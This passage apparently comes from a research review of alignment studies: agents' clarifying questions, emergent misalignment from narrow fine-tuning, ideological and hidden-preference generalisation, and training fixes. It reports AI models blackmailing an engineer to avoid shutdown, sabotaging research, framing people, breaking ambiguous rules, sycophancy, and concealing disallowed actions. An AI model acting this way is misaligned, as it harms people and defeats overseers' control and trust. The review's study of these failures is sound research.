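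On the Waterbirds pictures, this method was 11 percentage points more accurate than labelling the same number of pictures at random, and it reached the random method's final accuracy with a fifth of the labels. The model selected birds on the wrong background for labelling far more often than chance would predict, although it had no information that backgrounds were a problem. The difference was smaller on three other collections, where random selection needed 1.3 to 1.8 times as many labels.

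Networks without pretraining did no better when they selected their own examples, and some did worse. The researchers found that a pretrained network's internal features already separate bird type from background type. The network can therefore be uncertain about a picture because the two conflict, whereas a network without pretraining may be uncertain about almost anything.

Language models can write new questions instead of choosing them from a collection. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 interview people for five minutes about which articles they would read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or which email addresses a website should accept. The model then predicted their answers to new cases. Some of the 388 participants labelled examples or wrote a description of their preferences instead of being interviewed.

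The participants disagreed enough that their answers could not be predicted from common knowledge alone. The average entropy of their answers was 0.77 bits per question, the same as for a question that splits people 77% to 23%. Yes-or-no questions from GPT-4 led to better predictions than people's own descriptions in all three areas, although the study was too small to confirm the difference for the bread question. Open questions worked particularly well for articles. People generally found the interviews no more demanding than writing a description.

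Some participants described their preferences incorrectly. One wrote that an email address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one that ended in ".edu". Asking about a specific case can reveal a preference that the person would not have thought to mention.

### Recognising ambiguity without asking

GPT-4 asked those questions because the researchers had told it to. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested ten models without such an instruction, using 1,000 factual questions, 575 of them ambiguous. "Who played Annie?", for example, has a different answer for each film. Most models correctly identified about 60% to 80% of the ambiguous questions when asked whether a question was ambiguous. But when given only the questions, even the models that asked for clarification most often did so on only about 5% of the ambiguous ones.

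The gap recalls the dispute over whether a machine that understands its designers will act on that understanding. It may be smaller than it looks, because many of the models also called clear questions ambiguous. A model that called every question ambiguous would recognise 100% of the ambiguous ones. Su and Cardie think models learn to answer directly because raters reward answers that seem helpful, but they did not test this. The models were old by 2026 standards, with GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet among the newest.

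A model can reveal an ambiguity without asking a question. In *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, Saparina and Lapata (2025) trained models to list the possible readings of a request with an answer for each. They rewarded the models for covering the valid answers to ambiguous requests and for not inventing alternatives when a request was clear. This avoids a round of questions, but it suits a short question better than a week-long programming task.

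### Asking during longer tasks

Agents that write software can ask questions while they work, but they often don't ask the right ones. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 300 programming and database tasks, each with three to five necessary details removed, made vague or contradicted. An agent could get the correct details only by asking a simulated person about them. The table shows how often models succeeded in at least one of three attempts, the share of these details they asked about, and the share of their questions that were relevant.

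| Model and task | Success with all details | Success when it has to ask | Gaps asked about | Relevant questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, databases | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, databases | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.4, databases | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, programming | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, programming | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% |
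| GPT-5.4, programming | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% |

An agent has to close every gap to succeed. If it closed each of four gaps 61% of the time, independently, it would close all four in only 14% of attempts. The low success rates therefore measure how often agents finish the whole job correctly, and agents ask useful questions more often than that. Researchers trained a model with 32 billion parameters by rewarding it for relevant questions that covered the gaps. It then asked better questions and completed more tasks, and the improvement carried over between databases and programming.

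Claude Opus 4.6 asked questions about 61% of the gaps in a database task when it could look at the database, but only 11% when it could just read the task. Many gaps therefore become visible only after work begins. But Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, found that clarifying the goal loses nearly all its value once an agent is 10% of the way through a task. Clarifying which inputs to use helps until about halfway. After that, any clarification left agents worse off than never asking.

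### Tests from late 2026

In *SWE-Clar*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) told agents to settle the requirements with a client before writing any code. The 100 tasks came from real freelance jobs that had each paid at least $4,000, and another model played the client. GPT-6 Astra's software passed every check on 67% of the tasks, Claude Opus 5's on 63% and Claude Fable 5.1's on 60%.

The researchers also tested how much asking questions helped two weaker models. GPT-5.6 Luna succeeded on 6% of tasks when it could not ask anything, 49% when it could, and 75% when it had the complete requirements from the start. The figures for GLM-5.3 Flash were 5%, 39% and 71%. For both models, asking questions closed more than half of the gap between the lowest and highest success rates. Agents can also fail to use the answers they get. *SWE-INTERACT* (2026) reports that the strongest models solved about half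 as many tasks when a simulated user revealed the requirements bit by bit. Missing information was rarely the only cause of their remaining failures, because they also forgot requirements and introduced bugs.

Agents ask questions much less often when nobody tells them to settle the requirements first. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 48 tasks with the goal, context or constraints made ambiguous or left out. With full information, the agents succeeded 76.5% of the time.

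| What was unclear | Success when ambiguous | Success when missing |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | 25.0% | 12.5% |
| Context, such as which data to use | 27.8% | 19.4% |
| Constraints, such as which files are off limits | 33.7% | 0.0% |

The zero is partly due to the test's design, because success required agents to obey rules they had never seen. The result for ambiguous constraints is more worrying. Agents finished the work in 72.3% of those runs, but in more than half of the finished runs they broke a rule that their instructions had left open to interpretation.

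How often agents asked depended heavily on the harness, the software that gives a model its context and runs its tools. Agents asked in 26.6% of the unclear runs with one harness and in 8.5% to 10.7% with the other three. Huang and colleagues estimated that if every agent that asked had received complete information, the success rate would have risen by 24.1 percentage points for a missing goal but by only 6.6 for an ambiguous one. An ambiguous goal gives an agent something plausible to work on, which may make the problem harder to notice.

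### When the user does not know the answer

Questions help only if the user can answer them. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a shop owner whose checkout keeps timing out and who asks an agent to make it retry payments. Payments that time out have usually gone through, so a simple retry would charge customers twice. The owner hasn't looked at the request logs and wouldn't think to mention this, but an agent could find it there.

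The researchers built 64 tasks of this kind, in which the project's files or test runs contain enough evidence to work out every unstated requirement. Eight leading models had success rates 53 to 67 percentage points lower with the user's partial instruction than with a full specification. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate, for example, fell from 64.1% to 10.9%. In a sample of 100 failed attempts, some by weaker models, the agent replaced a documented rule with one of its own in 25 cases. In another 21, a test run had shown the problem but the agent never fixed it.

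After a failed delivery, a simulated user reported what had gone wrong, such as an order charged twice. The leading models fixed 45% of the reported problems on their next attempt. The most common mistake was repairing the reported case without finding the rule behind it. A complaint about one order is a single example that fits both "don't charge this order twice" and "never charge any order twice".

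## What language models infer from narrow fine-tuning data

When an agent infers the wrong rule from a user's complaint, the mistake affects only one job, but fine-tuning has longer-lasting effects. In fine-tuning, developers train a finished language model further on their own examples, often a few hundred or a few thousand. This changes the model's internal numbers, which changes its answers to everyone who uses it afterwards. A company might fine-tune a model to write in its house style or to answer questions about pensions. Users can ask the model about anything, but the examples cover one narrow subject and leave open how it should behave on every other.

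### Insecure code

Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models on ordinary programming requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw the answer didn't mention. The models learned to write insecure code, but also began to give harmful answers to messages unrelated to programming, even vague ones such as "I am bored". Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) note in *An Emergent Mirage* that models trained on matched control data did not show it.

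In the most informative control, users asked for insecure code and said they needed it for a computer security class. The answers contained the same code, but the broad misbehaviour disappeared. The table shows how three possible rules would handle the two kinds of request and an unrelated message.

| Rule | Ordinary request for code | Request for insecure code for a class | "I am bored" |
|---|---|---|---|
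| Do what the user asks | Secure code | Insecure code | Harmless suggestion |
| Put security holes in code | Insecure code | Insecure code | Harmless suggestion |
| Harm the user | Insecure code | Unclear | Harmful suggestion |

The original examples don't fit "do what the user asks", because nobody asked for a security hole. They fit the other two rules equally well, and none of them shows how to answer someone who is bored. In the class version, every example fits "do what the user asks". The model followed that rule before fine-tuning, so it can fit the data without learning a new one. On this reading, a sentence of context resolves the ambiguity by changing which rules fit, even though the code stays the same.

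The table doesn't show why a model would learn "harm the user" rather than the narrower rule about code. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Soligo and colleagues in which the general solution was more stable than the narrow one and training reached it more efficiently. Emergent misalignment would then be a case of simplicity bias in a model that had already learned a concept of malice in pretraining.

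### Other readings of the evidence

The class control also changes how much the model has to learn. A model that already writes insecure code on request needs little adjustment to fit the class examples, whereas the original examples require it to do something it would normally avoid. Zhang and colleagues found that in most of their runs, misalignment rose as the error on the training examples fell. They tried several schedules for raising and lowering the learning rate, looking for one that fitted the narrow data equally well but caused less misbehaviour elsewhere. None made a meaningful difference. If the size of the change matters as well as its meaning, the class control may work partly because it requires a smaller change.

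Fine-tuning can also erase some of a model's earlier safety training, whatever the new examples are about. Zhang and colleagues tested this with chemistry questions from a website where people vote on each other's answers. They trained one set of models on the highest-voted answer to each question and another on the lowest-voted. Both sets became broadly misaligned, the second more so. Popular chemistry answers don't seem to contain a malicious rule for a model to infer, so some of the damage probably comes from the fine-tuning itself. The greater misalignment in the second set is better evidence that the models also learned something from the content.

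A result in *From Data to Behavior* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is harder to reconcile with the idea that the models inferred malice. Qwen3-14B gave unsafe responses to 40.75% of the test prompts before fine-tuning, 45.40% after training on insecure code, and 47.85% after training on secure code. But these prompts were designed to make a model misbehave. Rao and colleagues saw little change on a similar benchmark of harmful requests, even in models that had begun to give harmful answers to harmless questions. So complying with harmful requests and giving harmful answers to harmless questions seem to be separate tendencies, and the class control concerns the second.

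Zhang and colleagues compared the misaligned model, question by question, with the pretrained model, which had not yet been taught to be an assistant. The two should behave much alike if fine-tuning simply removes a layer of safety training. But in the two larger sets of questions, their harmlessness scores had an average correlation of about 0.3, so one model's scores account for only about 9% of the variation in the other's. A model's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning predicted more of the variation in later scores, between 20% and 50%. What a model already associates with a question therefore affects how badly it will answer, but much of the outcome still depends on the training data.

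### Two hundred answers about economics

In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) asked whether data can have a similar effect to the insecure code even when a careful reviewer would approve it. They wrote 200 questions about economics and had a language model answer each one from a right-leaning, a left-leaning and a balanced position. The answers were dry, academic and factually defensible, and they did not mention parties or politicians. All the datasets passed OpenAI's screening for fine-tuning data.

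The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on each version and asked it about other subjects, such as criminal justice, the environment and medicine. Another model scored the political lean of each answer on a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows the average change in score from the original GPT-4.1. Negative numbers mean a shift to the right.

| Fine-tuning data | Number of answers | Average shift on other subjects |
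|---|---|---|
| Right-leaning economics | 200 | −0.186 |
| Left-leaning economics | 200 | +0.168 |
| Right-leaning business and finance advice | 62 | −0.135 |
| Left-leaning business and finance advice | 62 | +0.131 |
| Workplace advice that stresses structural causes | 50 | +0.152 |

The last three datasets resemble material that a company might use. The business advice covered topics such as pricing and revenue forecasts, and the workplace advice read like a personnel consultant's. Answers about everyday matters such as holidays and food also shifted, but answers to control questions, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing, barely changed.

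Graham and colleagues call this ideological generalisation. The 200 right-leaning answers fit both "favour free markets when discussing economics" and "answer as a conservative would". A person who read them might also guess the writer's other opinions, and would often be right. The broader conservative category is unintended only because the developer wanted the model to learn the economic views without the others.

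Training on the balanced answers also moved GPT-4.1 to the right, so the original model is not a neutral baseline for either shift. Comparing the left- and right-trained models with each other avoids this problem, because they were trained on the same questions with answers that differed only in slant. The size of the effect depends on the model and the test. Gemma-3, a smaller open model, shifted by −0.04 and +0.09. On a set of opinion-survey questions that needed no judge, GPT-4.1's partisan score went from +0.05 to +0.01 after right-leaning training and to +0.07 after left-leaning training.

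The models acquired more than a political identity. Graham and colleagues also used 85 leading questions to draw out hard-right views and 85 to draw out hard-left views, and scored the answers from 0 to 1 for extremity.

| Model | Hard-right questions | Hard-left questions |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-4.1 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| After right-leaning economics | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| After left-leaning economics | 0.17 | 0.37 |

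The right-trained model gave more extreme answers even to hard-left questions, where its score nearly tripled. A shift toward conservatism alone should not have caused this. Fine-tuning seems to have changed the model's opinions and made it less cautious in general, which the chemistry answers also suggest.

Some of the spread may come simply from a shared word. When asked to choose between physical directions, such as which way to turn at a fork, the original model picked the "right" options (right, clockwise, starboard) 47% of the time, compared with 54% for the right-trained model and 42% for the left-trained one. No model changed its choices between east and west. Graham and colleagues suggest that this effect is a shallow association between words.

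### When good advice is also longer advice

Good examples might undo the broad misalignment that bad examples can cause, and earlier work had reported that a small number were enough. Rao and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe advice about the same questions, then on the risky advice again. At checkpoints during training, they sampled 50 answers to each of eight harmless questions and had another model judge them.

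Training on the risky advice produced emergent misalignment, and training on as few as 40 safe examples removed most of it. When the researchers trained the model on the risky advice again, it stayed well behaved. They then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After they rewrote the safe answers to a similar length, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and a second round of risky advice could misalign the model again.

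The recovery data was also ambiguous because it fitted both "give safe advice" and "give long answers", just as the news articles in Haroon's Urdu collection fitted both "true" and "short". Designers who looked only at the first result would have concluded that a few good examples give lasting protection.

Rao and colleagues call both misalignment and realignment extremely brittle. Their evidence is stronger for realignment, because they reproduced the original misalignment but found that the recovery depended on the length of the answers. They used one model and mainly one set of financial advice, but their results show that a matched control has to match more than the subject. The class control keeps the code the same, so answer length can't explain that result, but many other comparisons between "good" and "bad" datasets are less closely matched.

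### Forecasting the effect before training

Developers could avoid some of these surprises if they knew what a dataset would do before they trained on it. Wang and colleagues tried to predict this without changing the model. They passed the training examples through the untrained model, recorded its internal activity at the end of each example, and averaged the results. They then added this average to the model's activity while it answered test questions:

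ã = a + αh

Here a is the model's normal activity at a given layer, h is its average activity on the training data at that layer, and α sets the strength. If the data contains a consistent tendency, adding h should shift the model's answers in the same direction as training on that data would.

They tested the method on text that people and language models had screened to remove any sign of a preference, such as a liking for pandas. A keyword search and a review by GPT-4o found nothing wrong with the data. Training on it still changed what a model named as its favourite animal, place or leader. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named each target.

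| Hidden preference | Before training | After training | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 30.0% | 25.8% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 11.2% | 13.0% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 98.4% | 22.0% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 3.4% | 83.0% |

The forecasts for pandas and the UK were close. The Reagan forecast had the right direction but predicted a mild preference, when the actual one was near-total. The New York forecast was wrong in direction as well as size. Training on ordinary data without the hidden preference also cut New York's share, to 0.8%, so the fall probably came from the general effects of fine-tuning, which the method doesn't simulate.

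These figures also overstate how well the method would work in practice, because Wang and colleagues tried a range of values for α and reported the best result. A developer would have to choose α without knowing the result of real training. However, the method takes roughly a fifth of the computing time of real training, and four examples were enough to predict that the preference for Reagan would rise.

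Graham and colleagues suggest a simpler preview: putting five of the training examples in the original model's prompt and seeing how its answers change. On new economics questions, this reproduced most of the effect of fine-tuning. On other subjects, it usually indicated the direction of the shift, but the fine-tuned models moved further, and sometimes they moved when the preview had shown no change. With the insecure code, the preview did not produce broad misalignment. The researchers consider this correct behaviour for a test of prompting, since a prompt can't override safety training. But a developer who relied on the preview to check the insecure-code data would have wrongly concluded that the data was safe.

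Both previews also need somebody to choose the test questions. They make it easier to check for an ambiguity the developer already suspects, but a developer who never asks about favourite animals won't find the pandas. Graham and colleagues note the same limitation in their own measurements, which cannot detect a shift on a subject they didn't think to include.

### Describing the evaluator in the prompt

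The computer security class example suggests that developers can steer what a model infers by adding context that gives the training data a harmless explanation. Researchers have since turned this into a method called inoculation prompting, in which the training prompts explicitly justify the unwanted behaviour. The model is then less likely to behave that way when a prompt doesn't justify it.

Harris and colleagues propose evaluation-conditioned training, in which each training prompt includes a label for the reliability or bias of the person or program giving the feedback. When people later use the model, the prompt describes an ideal evaluator, which did not appear in training.

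One of their experiments shows how a label can separate two rules, "check the sum" and "always agree", that earn the same average reward. A model saw a one-digit addition and a user's answer, and had to say whether the answer was correct. If the user was wrong, the model earned 1 point for saying so and s points for agreeing, where s measured how easily the evaluator fell for flattery. During training, s varied between 0.5 and 1.5. If all values in that range are equally likely, agreeing with a wrong answer earns 1 point on average, the same as correcting it. When the user was right, agreeing was the better choice, and both rules led to it. The average reward therefore doesn't favour either rule if the model can't see s.

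When a label gives s, the two rules lead to different behaviour. Correcting the user earns more reward than agreeing when s is below 1, and less when s is above 1. A model that learns this pattern should correct the user when the label indicates that the evaluator can't be flattered at all, even though the training data included no values of s below 0.5.

| Training | False approvals | Correct verdicts |
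|---|---|---|
| No label | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Labels in random order | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| Correct labels | 21.6% | 73.8% |

The untrained model's rate of false approvals was 47.4%, and training without labels left it about the same, as expected from the equal rewards. The results with random labels show that extra text in the prompt was not enough. The average for correct labels combines six runs in which the model learned to use the label and three in which it stayed sycophantic.

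In their other experiment, Harris and colleagues trained a model only on politically biased articles, each with a label such as "moderate conservative" or "strong progressive". With the label "unbiased" in the prompt, this model was even-handed in 64.8% of cases, compared with 49.8% for a model trained on the same articles without labels. The original model, which was not trained on any of the articles, scored 82.0%, so the labels recovered a little under half of the even-handedness lost in the biased training. The researchers treat the result as showing only the direction of the effect, because the original model refused more often and the grader was a language model from the same family as the one that wrote the articles.

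The method depends on developers being able to describe the flaws in their feedback. Once they notice that an evaluator likes to be agreed with, they can write that in the label. They can't label a flaw that nobody has noticed, though the researchers hope that a model will extend the pattern to an ideal evaluator by itself.

### Adding other kinds of example

The more familiar remedy is to add examples on which the rules give different answers. Graham and colleagues tried a simple version by mixing their economics answers with an equal amount of general assistant data. The left-trained model kept about half of its shift and still differed significantly from the original in all ten political categories, while the right-trained model differed significantly in only two. This is roughly what we would expect if most of the general data had nothing to do with politics. A left-wing model would explain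 how to boil an egg the same way as the original, so training on that answer doesn't count against a general left-wing rule.

*Broadening the training set for alignment*, an essay posted online, argues for choosing the extra examples more deliberately. Its analogy is a network trained to recognise forks. If every fork in the training set has three to five tines, the network may do well on a new four-tined fork but fail on one with two or six, even if the lighting and camera angle varied widely in training. The essay recommends adding more kinds of decision to the training data and varying the settings for each. Some of the new decisions would be ones a chatbot rarely faces, such as whether to help a user copy the model out of its developer's control, or whether to adopt a new goal after hearing a strong argument for it.

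The essay also explains how this could backfire. Suppose developers train a system to seek power in most of its work, then add examples in which it concludes that it would never seek power. A system that reasons well might notice the conflict and decide that the added examples were wrong about it. The essay reports no experiments. Developers would also still have to work out which dimensions their data does not cover, a task Soares thought very difficult.

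### Training on reasons

In fictional scenarios, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the models' safety training was too narrow. Nearly all of it was ordinary chat, with no examples of a model using tools to act by itself. The chat examples didn't establish how the model should act as an agent, and it apparently fell back on portrayals of AIs in the fiction it was trained on. One sign of this was that Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in a scenario when the AI had a name other than Claude.

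The researchers first had Claude generate thousands of scenarios like those in the tests and trained on transcripts in which the AI did not misbehave. They then generated new responses in which the AI also explained its ethical reasoning. For a third dataset they used different scenarios, in which a user facing an ethical dilemma asks for advice and the AI gives a thoughtful answer but takes no action itself. The table gives the average rate of misbehaviour on three tests, which covered blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. A token is a word or part of one.

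| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Amount | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Scenarios like the tests, good behaviour only | About 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Scenarios like the tests, with ethical reasoning | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More scenarios with ethical reasoning | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users with dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

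The 15% is surprisingly high, since every transcript showed the right behaviour in a situation much like the test. A transcript in which an AI ignores an opportunity for sabotage fits "act with integrity", but it also fits "get on with the task and pay no attention to the emails". If the AI also explains why sabotage would be wrong, the second rule doesn't account for the explanation, so written reasons can work like examples that distinguish between the two rules.

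The datasets' effects differed most on tests that did not resemble them. Training on scenarios like the tests did not reduce misbehaviour on a separate automated audit, while the model trained on advice had the best overall score there. Two released models show the same pattern. After Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the test-like scenarios, its blackmail rate fell to nearly zero, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on them. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on cases like those in a test is risky, because the model can stop misbehaving on the test while most of the underlying problem remains.

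It is less certain that the reasons themselves made the difference. To produce the advice, Claude drafted each answer and then rewrote it to match its constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave and why. Without the rewriting, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training. So switching the training examples from actions to advice was not enough, and the quality of the answers mattered a great deal. But the rewriting may have improved the advice as well as the reasons, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

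### How far alignment training carries

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. The stories did not target the test scenarios. A large set of these documents cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and the benefit persisted through later reinforcement learning. Afterwards, a model still gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what it believes itself, so it had learned facts about a character without fully applying them to its own behaviour.

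In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, OpenAI got a less encouraging result from a similar approach. Its researchers trained a model on documents about aligned or misaligned AIs before the final stages of training. Documents about misaligned AIs made the model behave worse in settings close to those the documents described, but the effect tended to disappear after training in reasoning. On more realistic chat and agent tests, the kind of document made little difference. OpenAI and Anthropic used different models, documents and tests, any of which could explain the different results. OpenAI describes its results as early, and Anthropic's researchers say that other developers may not get the same benefit from Anthropic's methods.

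In both OpenAI's result and emergent misalignment, the training data fitted a narrow rule and a broad one, and developers could not tell from the data which the model would learn. Training on the misaligned documents changed behaviour only in settings close to those in the documents, whereas training on insecure code changed it on unrelated subjects.

Training against one well-defined failure can generalise further than the blackmail scenarios suggest. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents search for training methods to reduce ten known problems, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. The agents worked on several benchmarks at once, so a rule that fit only one was less likely to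 succeed. Each method also had to fix a failure that somebody had already defined and measured, whereas the audits of Claude looked for many kinds of misbehaviour.

Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the internal workings of models, also wants to anticipate how training will shape a model's alignment. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that the team has turned towards current safety problems because Claude and other AI systems have aimed cyber exploits at real people and systems, and have tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. The team wants to find the causes of such behaviour.
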